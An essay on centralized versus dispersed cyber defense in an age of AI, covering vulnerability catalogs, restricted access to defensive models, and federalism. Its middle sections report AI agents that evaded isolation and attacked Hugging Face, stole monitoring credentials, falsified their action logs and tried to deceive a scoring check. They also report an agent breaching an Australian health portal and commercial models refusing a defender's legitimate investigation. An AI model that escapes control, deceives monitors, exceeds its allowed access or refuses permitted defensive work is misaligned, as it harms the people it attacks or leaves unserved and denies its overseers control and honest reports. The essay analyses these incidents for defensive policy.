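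The Pentagon's research agency responded within weeks by funding a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). Networks elsewhere soon had their own teams, because one office in Pittsburgh could not know every organization's computers or answer calls in every language. In October 1989 another worm spread through networks used by NASA and the US Department of Energy, and the teams had trouble coordinating. They founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990.

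FIRST now has more than 700 member teams from governments, companies and universities, none of which can give orders to another. A new team needs the backing of existing members, so the others have some reason to trust its warnings. FIRST also maintains common standards, including color labels that show how widely a recipient may share a warning. Each team remains responsible for its own network but gains access to far more expertise than it could afford to hire.

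The forum has little power over its independent member teams, but it must obey the laws of the country where it is based, so the network can still depend on one government. FIRST is an American nonprofit, and in 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of US export rules. Malware that reaches Huawei's customers can spread to other networks, so the suspension may have weakened warnings for the remaining members as well as for Huawei.

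### One catalog, one contract

If two companies warn about a software flaw, their customers need to know whether both warnings are about the same one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known flaw a shared number. Hundreds of organizations in many countries assign the numbers, usually for flaws in their own products. But a single nonprofit, MITRE, maintains the central catalog under a contract with a single US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

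In April 2025 MITRE warned that this contract was about to expire. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the website would stay up, but MITRE would stop adding new vulnerabilities after 16 April. MITRE expected harm to national databases, security tools and incident response. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last minute, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. Matt Hartman, then a senior CISA official, said the problem was contract administration, not funding, and that CISA had resolved it before any lapse. Even on his account, a worldwide service depended on one agency handling a contract on time.

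CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rival organizations were already forming. Pete Allor, a member of the program's board, co-founded the CVE Foundation to explore ways of running the catalog that relied less on one government. The EU agency ENISA developed its own identification system, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers as a precaution.

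If each organization has its own reserved block of numbers, several can number flaws at the same time without giving two flaws the same number. They would still have to compare reports, or one flaw could end up with two numbers. Both tasks require only a rule for dividing the numbers and a way to exchange records, and no single organization has to produce the whole catalog.

Funding could also come from several sources. If one funder pays for everything and has a 10% chance of withdrawing, the catalog has a 10% chance of losing its whole budget. If five funders each pay a fifth and each independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing, the catalog has less than a 1% chance of losing more than half its budget.

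CISA has so far preferred to strengthen its own role. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* described plans from September 2025 in which the agency appeared to assert control over the program. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CISA and MITRE later renegotiated the contract, and the program now appears to have protected funding in CISA's budget. The 24-member CVE board learned in January 2026 that there would be no funding gap in March. But the board is mostly advisory, and MITRE declined one member's repeated requests to see the contract.

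The catalog is also growing faster, partly because AI models find so many flaws. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries between January and 18 September 2026, or about 257 a day. At that rate, a one-month interruption would leave about 7,700 flaws without a CVE number.

A law could make another near-lapse less likely, but it would also tie the program more closely to one government. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposed addition to the 2027 US defense bill. By August, officials were warning against rules that would make the program less adaptable, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

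In September, as the number of reported flaws rose, CISA published a framework for improving the catalog's data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). According to SC Media, the framework's measures of success include how quickly the program makes decisions and how many conflicts of interest it resolves. The contract is now more secure, but the program still depends on one agency.

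### Who gets the strongest defensive AI?

Another organization could afford to run a copy of a flaw catalog, but few can afford to train frontier models, so defenders have to rely on the companies that train them. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their strongest cyber tools because a model that finds flaws for a hospital can also find them for an attacker.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It offered them and over 40 other organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model and up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months. Anthropic then added about 150 organizations from over 15 countries, including some in healthcare, water and power. 9to5Mac (2026) cites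 a *Financial Times* report that Samsung and NATO were among them.

OpenAI's Daybreak program relies more on intermediaries. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how approved security companies, such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Accenture, use OpenAI's models on their customers' behalf. Daybreak Blue covers general defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers more sensitive tasks such as simulated attacks.

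| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak partner program |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | About 200 organizations, mostly ones that run or maintain important software | Approved security companies and consultancies |
| Who approves them | Anthropic, under its own security requirements | OpenAI, after reviewing applications |
| How a town hospital might benefit | Its software supplier finds and fixes flaws, or the hospital itself gains admission | It hires an approved company, which keeps control of the model access |

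In both programs, the supplier chooses its customers, whereas in Lakewood a city decides whether to buy and the sheriff does not select which cities deserve protection. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has argued it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Still, OpenAI decides which companies become partners, and those companies decide which hospitals to serve.

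Careful selection helps limit misuse, because the risk grows with the number of organizations that have access. If each organization has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider misuse its access, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 39% with 50 organizations and 87% with 200. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need advanced cyber tools. At that scale, a company cannot check every applicant as thoroughly, and most small hospitals will depend on somebody else's access.

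Money is now a smaller obstacle for those hospitals. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*, reports that OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access and support over six months, giving priority to organizations short of resources. A subsidy from the supplier makes the service affordable but gives hospitals no say over its terms. After six months, they may have reorganized their security around a product whose future price they do not know.

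### When the supplier stops

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the order came from the US Commerce Department. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

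The government cited national security. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 in late June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, which was 19 days after the shutdown.

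A second American supplier might not have helped a foreign hospital much. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Companies that compete on price and service can still be subject to the same government. To be protected against an order like the one in June, the hospital would need a second supplier in another country or a model it runs itself.

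Companies can also withdraw access for their own reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Cursor makes a programming tool, and its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. The programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had no part in the sale. A hospital that gets its defensive AI through a security company could lose it in the same way if that company were sold.

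### A few months behind

Open-weight models give defenders a fallback that no supplier can withdraw. In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. A hospital that lost access to a closed model could therefore switch to an open one a few months behind it, provided it had the equipment and staff to run it.

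Those months can matter a lot, because attackers can download the same models. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in January, and open-weight models cannot find it until June. If the supplier writes a fix in two months and the hospital installs it in another two, the hospital is safe by May. If they have to wait for an open-weight model to find the flaw, they start this work when the attackers start theirs. Programs such as Glasswing are valuable mainly because of this head start, and excluded hospitals benefit only if someone inside the program fixes the software they use.

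A global ban on publishing the most dangerous models would remove this fallback for flaws that only those models can find. Governments that agree on such a ban should give defenders another way to use these models. For example, they could pay institutes in several countries to run restricted models for defenders under common access rules.

### A service that can become control

The county sheriff, the catalog of flaws and an AI company can all produce something on a large scale for many independent buyers. Whether they gain control over those buyers depends less on their size than on what happens when they stop. A buyer can safely lose a supplier if

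time needed to switch ≤ notice + time it can manage without the service.

Suppose a hospital needs 60 days to move to another monitoring company and can manage for 5 days with its own staff. The 76 days between OpenAI's announcement about Cursor and the proposed shutoff would be enough time to switch. If the service stopped without notice, as Anthropic's models did in June, the hospital could spend up to 55 days without adequate protection. It could shorten that period by keeping a second contract, storing its records in a common format and practicing with the replacement in advance.

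A supplier that passes this test may still be dishonest, so the buyer still has to check its work. A supplier can also gain influence without cutting anyone off, by treating customers unequally. If it can quietly send its best warnings to favored hospitals first, the others have reason to stay on good terms with it. A rule that all customers receive urgent warnings at the same time would remove much of this power without reducing the economies of scale.

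When there is no good substitute, as with the newest closed models, buyers can't credibly threaten to leave, so they need enforceable rights. In return for large public contracts, governments could require a company to publish its criteria for access, give notice before ending access except in an emergency, and let an independent body review refusals. The June 2026 order suggests that similar limits should apply to governments, since a notice period in a contract with Anthropic would not have delayed the Commerce Department.

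## Can dispersed defenders keep up with a coordinated AI attacker?

A hospital that can change suppliers depends less on any one of them, but it may still respond too slowly to an attack. Neighboring hospitals have to agree on who does what, and national agencies have to ask each other for help. An attacker made up of many copies of one AI system might need little of this bargaining. The copies have the same abilities and may have the same aims, and each can share what it learns within seconds. The most serious objection to dispersed defense is that every boundary between defenders may slow them down without slowing the attacker.

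### Can defenders copy a winning strategy?

In the 2019 essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a similar contest. He imagined that misaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and humans the other 99%. If the humans formed 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and humans as a whole would keep about 99% of all influence.

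The strategy-stealing argument assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a human group of similar size has an equivalent one. The group would need aligned AI of comparable ability to carry it out. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing proof shows that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

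The assumption weakens if humans find it harder to work together than AI systems do. Christiano considered whether AI systems with simple, explicit aims might form one efficient coalition while humans failed to form 99 equally efficient ones. He did not expect this to be a big problem, because people who disagree about how to use resources can still agree on how to divide them.

Whether he is right depends partly on how fast events move. Suppose the misaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources and doubles them every year, while the human groups lose half of each year's gain to bargaining and grow by only 50%. The AI would match all the humans combined after about 16 years. If the growth rates were 10% and 5% instead, this would take about 99 years. Bargaining would still take half of the humans' gains, but they would have far more time to find ways to coordinate with less loss.

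Hospitals could copy the way a coordinated AI attacker is organized. Copying its attacks would not help, since breaking into somebody else's computers does not restore patient records. Fifty hospitals could run defensive AI agents that exchange warnings automatically, as long as their directors had agreed beforehand on what the agents may share and do.

### How 1,200 agents worked together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how they cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents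 apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Much of what the investigators found supports the worry about copies. Over 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours of the first message. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances on the test. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. When the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the 533 agents already active in the exchange quickly joined in. The investigators concluded that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones, even with a lot of time.

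But the agents also had trouble coordinating. They duplicated work and got in each other's way, and their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict even though they had developed rules for reserving or vetoing an action. Copies can evidently spread errors as easily as discoveries, since the agents shared a mistaken belief that the test's scoring system would check how they had reached each answer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the investigators as saying that nearly all of the agents' effort went into deceiving this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set one up.

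The Hugging Face incident was a test that went wrong, and a sustained campaign could look quite different. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards. The attack lost momentum after many of the test runs, including those of all its main coordinators, ended around the start of 12 July. A determined attacker would have restarted them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

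The investigation has limits too. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted anything important that it removed. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Who noticed, and who acted?

The investigators did not examine OpenAI's response. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The dates for Hugging Face's response also draw on the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and on Wijk and colleagues.

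| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet against the rules | A team at OpenAI observes some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | OpenAI's responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, repairs it and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
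| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off their access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as an ordinary customer |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert | Staff begin stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | The two companies find the same stolen credentials in their investigations | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, then the public |

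OpenAI's first clear chance to prevent the attack came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Its staff had received the alert and had the power to stop the run. An outside authority could have acted faster only if it already had inspectors in the company. A duty to notify might have helped by making somebody outside the team ask why the run should continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

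Putting defense in one organization does not by itself solve coordination problems. One team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the agents had built a message exchange or understand why it mattered.

A central authority might have made the most difference after 5 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, and agents reached the internet again the day after that. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's approval to restart, the regulator could have demanded a fuller investigation, though its staff would have needed enough skill to see what the company's leaders had missed. If OpenAI had only been required to notify the regulator, it could have sent its report and restarted on the same day.

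During the break-in, Hugging Face was better placed than any national agency because it had the records and controlled the machines. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the weekend intrusion. Its analysts then used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken people days. But rules that AI companies had set centrally hindered this local defender. The commercial models the analysts tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

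Tracing the source took another week. Each company had part of the evidence, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. A duty to report the attack on Hugging Face would not have helped OpenAI much at this stage, because OpenAI did not know until 20 July that it had anything to report. But a duty that also covered serious internal incidents would have applied on 5 July. An office that received that report, and then one from Hugging Face on 13 July, might have connected them within a day or two. The office would have needed people who could compare technical records, but no power to give orders to either company.

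### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

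The Australian government first heard about the incident on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. According to The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, an account on a Russian technology site, OpenAI discovered the incident in August while reviewing its models' behavior. If that secondhand date is right, nobody knew for the first 44 to 74 days, and OpenAI knew for another 10 to 40 days before it told the government. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened only the second period.

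A larger national center might not have noticed the breach sooner either. The portal belonged to a national agency, Services Australia, and the country has a national cyber security center, but government systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI was best placed to see what its agent was doing. To shorten the first period, it would have needed a duty to look for such behavior as well as to report it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal of this kind, under which AI companies would systematically log incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

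The notice also went to the wrong place. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public mailbox. The agency informed the national cyber security center five days later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach several days after that. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also refers to delays in Canberra. A duty to notify therefore has to specify a recipient, and one emergency contact for the whole country would be better than a separate mailbox at every agency. This would centralize only the receipt of notices and give nobody control over the agencies' computers.

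The Geek reports that the incident happened during OpenAI's internal tests, though Asianet Newsable said it was unclear whether the agent was being tested. Either way, the agent appears to have been looking for an answer to a research question, and there is no sign of a sustained campaign against Australia. An attacker trying to stay in the system could have done far more in 84 days.

### Deciding before the emergency

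Dispersed defenders do not have to bargain during an attack if they have agreed beforehand who may do what. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its own tests. Severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was judging its own system with hindsight.

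Such a rule reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it should stop. Whether this is sensible depends on the costs. If p is the chance that an alert is real, L is the harm that a pause would prevent and c is the cost of pausing, then staff should pause whenever

p > c/L.

If pausing a test costs $50,000 and an escape costs $5 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1%. Hospital staff know which interruptions their patients can tolerate, so they can set such thresholds for their own machines before an emergency.

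Delay matters a lot when an attack spreads by itself. If the number of infected machines doubles every two hours, a single infected machine is still the only one after half an hour, but there are 4,096 after a day. A technician with standing permission to disconnect a server can act within that half hour, while a regional committee may not have met by the end of the day. The permission should name the machines it covers and expire unless a second person confirms it, because emergency powers often stay in place after the emergency ends.

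Automatic isolation is faster still, because the machine cuts its own connections when a sensor detects an intruder. But an attacker who can imitate the warning signs could make fifty hospitals disconnect themselves. One remedy is to cut only the outside connections at first, so doctors can still use the records stored in the building.

The sensor also has to be out of the attacker's reach. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only in small tests. OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs several independent controls. For a hospital, this could mean a separate device that watches traffic leaving the building and doesn't rely on the server's own records.

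### Networks that come apart

Defenders can isolate part of a network quickly only if its parts can work separately. OpenAI ran its agents in separate environments, but they could all reach the same service for installing software, and they made contact with each other through it. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from the research environment. The laboratory that the town hospital shares with three neighboring towns is a similar weak point, since it connects institutions that otherwise have little contact.

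Even partial separation can have a large effect. Let R be the average number of other hospitals that each infected hospital infects. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts in one hospital reaches about 1/(1 − R) hospitals in total before it dies out. That is 10 hospitals when R is 0.9 and 2.5 when R is 0.6. If R is above 1, the infection can keep spreading until it runs out of hospitals to infect. Hospitals that cut a few unnecessary connections therefore protect many others too.

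Separating hospital systems delays information that doctors want at once, such as laboratory test results. A hospital can reduce the disruption by storing recent results locally and by practicing for an hour or two with the connection off. Without such practice, staff may hesitate to disconnect even when they have permission.

Technical barriers also don't stop persuasion. In the July incident, some agents acted as recruiters and pressed others to sacrifice their own tests for the group. A compromised hospital could likewise send its neighbors a convincing request to reopen a connection. Staff should confirm such a request through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a call to a known phone number.

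### When all the defenses share a flaw

Fifty hospitals could coordinate most easily by all running the same defensive AI. This would match the attacker's advantage but give every hospital the same weaknesses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyze a similar danger in finance, where many institutions may come to rely on AI agents built on the same model. The preprint is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland or the Federal Reserve Board, where they work.

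Their first relevant result is that a shared model creates a minimum level of risk that does not fall as the number of agents grows. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 2% chance per month of failing for reasons of its own. About 20 fail in a normal month, and 50 failures would be very unusual. Suppose they also share a model with a 1% chance per month of a flaw that disables them all. Adding another 9,000 hospitals makes the share that fail individually more predictable, but every hospital still fails in about one month in a hundred.

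Using several suppliers changes the pattern. The figures assume that each supplier serves an equal share of the hospitals and has an independent 1% chance of a disabling flaw.

| Number of suppliers | At least one fails | At least half the hospitals fail | All hospitals fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.06% | 0.000001% |

Using more suppliers makes it more likely that at least one will fail, but much less likely that all will fail at once. This suits emergency care, which can continue if some suppliers still work, better than the containment of dangerous models, where a single failure can be enough to cause harm. The benefit depends on suppliers failing independently, which is hard to achieve because four security products may all run on the same AI model.

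A deliberate attacker makes uniform defenses more dangerous. Nagaraj and Lee find that the minimum risk rises with the number of users if the attacker's prize grows in proportion to that number and the cost of the attack does not. Suppose a flaw costs $5 million to find and each hospital is worth $10,000 to the attacker. A product used by 1,600 hospitals is then worth $16 million to the attacker. If the hospitals divide equally among four products, each product is worth only $4 million, which is less than the cost of finding a flaw. But if AI lowers that cost to $1 million, all four become worthwhile targets. Variety would still limit the damage from each attack, but it would no longer deter the attacker.

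Nagaraj and Lee's other main result is that when harm can spread between institutions, separate defenders invest too little in prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far the harm can reach. This agrees with the earlier work on interdependent security among airlines and computer networks. They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. A central authority would then be keeping defenses varied, because a hospital that picks the most popular product has little reason to consider the risk this adds for everyone else.

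They go further and argue that only prevention, not monitoring, can lower the risk of irreversible, system-wide harm. Much of this follows from their assumptions that review cannot intercept an irreversible action and that nothing done while the system is running changes how often such actions occur. Their numbers are illustrative, and they have not fitted the model to real data. The conclusion fits a leak of patient records, which nobody can take back. It fits an outage less well, because a hospital can restore a server from a backup, so spotting the intruder early still helps a lot.

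Hospitals that use different defensive models could still exchange warnings quickly if they followed common technical standards. Using different models might also help catch a false belief that copies of one model would all accept, like the one about the scoring system that occupied the agents in July.

### When is one decision-maker faster?

Local action is faster when the information and the controls are in the same place, as they were at Hugging Face and OpenAI in July. Involving a central body only adds delay unless the local staff are absent or unable to act.

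A shared body has the advantage when no single defender can see enough of an attack to understand it. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed a week to discover that they were investigating the same event. If fifty hospitals each notice one odd login, none may consider it worth an alarm, but an office that receives all fifty reports can see the pattern. Defensive agents could send such reports within seconds. The office needs to decide what to tell everyone, but it can let each hospital decide how to respond.

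The July attack is also a reason to make dangerous systems easy to stop but harder to start. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests proved wrong, and requiring an outside reviewer's approval would have added a second judgment before the tests restarted.

The case for a single commander is strongest when a response works only if everybody acts together. OpenAI controlled all 1,200 agents in the July incident and could shut them down itself, but a criminal group might spread that many over a hundred computing providers. If the providers stopped 95% of them, 60 would remain, slightly more than the group that formed in the first few hours of the July exchange. Those 60 could warn each other and move to new machines.

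Voluntary cooperation would probably leave some of the attacker's accounts active. Even if each of a hundred providers is 95% likely to act within an hour, independently of the others, there is only about a 0.6% chance that all of them will. A body that could require every provider to suspend the same list of accounts at an agreed minute would have an advantage. It would still depend on the providers to carry out the order, but it would not need access to the hospitals' own machines.

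## Does a limited center stay limited?

A body that can order every computing provider to suspend the same accounts at the same time could stop a large group of criminal AI agents, but it could also silence a newspaper or an opposition party. Its founders would write limits into its charter, and its members would have to trust those limits to hold for decades. Some people who worry about dangerous technology think the world may need such a body anyway.

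### The case for a strong center

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom considers that luck.

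Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

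He finds the milder remedies incomplete. Secrets leak, or other people rediscover them. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If the number required could lie anywhere between one and ten thousand, with each tenfold step equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number required falls between the new total and the old one. Halving covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step, and the range contains four such steps, so the probability is about 0.3/4, or 7.5%.

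The two remaining capacities are policing that stops nearly everyone who prepares an act of mass destruction, and global governance that can hold states to an agreement they have strong reasons to break. The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 people each made one attempt, and police had a 99.99% chance of stopping each attempt, police would have only a 45% chance of stopping them all.

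He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers investigate suspicious activity. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also argues against waiting for a clear danger, because the system would take years to build and a newly published discovery might leave only hours or days to respond.

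Bostrom briefly lists the drawbacks. Surveillance could help despots survive a rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government would be a single point of failure, since a regime with a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better one. Even an unused surveillance system creates a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation and showing each official only the information their task requires. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

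In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. For AI, Bostrom's argument applies best to models that could help almost anyone make a biological weapon, and less well to attacks on hospitals, which can recover from some failures. Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored suppliers make synthetic DNA. These would cover fewer dangers than the Panopticon, but the center would need much less power.

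### Madison's double security

James Madison wanted defense in central hands, though he did not expect rulers to be good. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be made to control itself. He considered elections the main check, but thought experience had shown the need for others, and that written boundaries between offices were not enough. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," meaning that each office needed legal means to resist the others and officials with a personal interest in using them.

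Officials should also have as little say as possible in choosing the members of other offices, and should not depend on those offices for their pay. Madison allowed an exception for appointing judges, because they need special qualifications and, since they serve for life, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

In a federation, the people divide power between two levels of government, and each level divides its share among separate departments. Madison called this a "double security", because the governments check each other while each also checks itself. A national cyber agency with regional branches would not provide this security if it appointed, paid and could dismiss the regional directors.

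Madison doubted that small governments were naturally freer, because one faction can easily form a majority in a small place and oppress everyone else. He expected an independent Rhode Island to prove this. An unjust majority is harder to assemble in a large republic because it contains so many interests. A national authority might therefore protect a clinic from its own town council when the clinic serves an unpopular minority.

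### A ruler who needs fewer people

Rulers in Madison's time needed soldiers to fight and clerks to process orders, and any of them could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove this dependence. They described three dangers. AI systems might be loyal to a particular leader rather than to the law. Insiders might build secret loyalties into systems that armies or governments later use. A few people might have access to much stronger AI than anyone else.

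An unlawful order can be much less likely to succeed when a ruler needs many people to carry it out. If each official is 95% likely to obey, independently of the others, five officials would all obey 77% of the time, but a hundred would almost never all obey, for the same reason that the hundred computing providers would rarely all act within an hour.

Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that whether administrators carry out orders that violate rights also depends on what they expect their colleagues to do. Well-known human rights laws can coordinate those expectations, because everyone knows that everyone else knows the rules. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, consider expectations about the next government. Officials have less reason to take part in unlawful acts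 if they think a law-abiding successor will not enforce them. AI systems that replaced these officials would have no careers to protect, so their developers would have to train them to refuse unlawful orders.

Rulers may also accept limits because they need support. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models leaders who are tempted to break costly promises to past supporters. People will not support a leader they expect to break such promises, so a leader can recruit more supporters by accepting a court that could remove a leader who does. A leader who relies on AI systems instead of supporters has less reason to accept such a court.

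A coup of this kind might not benefit the person behind it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control the AI at the same time. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

These arguments concern future AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and they do not show how likely a coup is. But they give a reason to keep people involved in a defense authority's most coercive acts. If technicians at each hospital have to carry out a disconnection order, the response will be slower, but many people will be able to refuse if the order is unlawful.

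### Why a federal bargain might hold

Barry Weingast's conditions for a stable federalism, as *Market Preserving Federalism in the USA* summarizes them, include self-enforcing limits, meaning that officials at every level have an interest in keeping to them. De Figueiredo and Weingast, in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), explain why it is difficult to make limits self-enforcing. A strong center may overwhelm its members, but under a weak one the members may leave the work to each other, and fixing either problem tends to worsen the other. For instance, resources that help a center repel an outside enemy also make it harder for members to resist the center.

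Some groups can manage without a center. In a model that de Figueiredo and Weingast take from Bendor and Mookherjee, each state can pay 1 toward a shared good, and each payment produces a total benefit of β, divided equally. Every state pays until any state defaults, and then all stop for good. If a benefit next year is worth a fraction δ of the same benefit today, and βδ is below 1, cooperation can last in a group of at most

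n* = β(1 − δ)/(1 − βδ).

With β = 1.1 and δ = 0.9, at most 11 states can keep cooperating on their own. If δ falls to 0.8, not even two can. A larger or less patient group needs a body to detect and punish defaults, and that body can then abuse its position.

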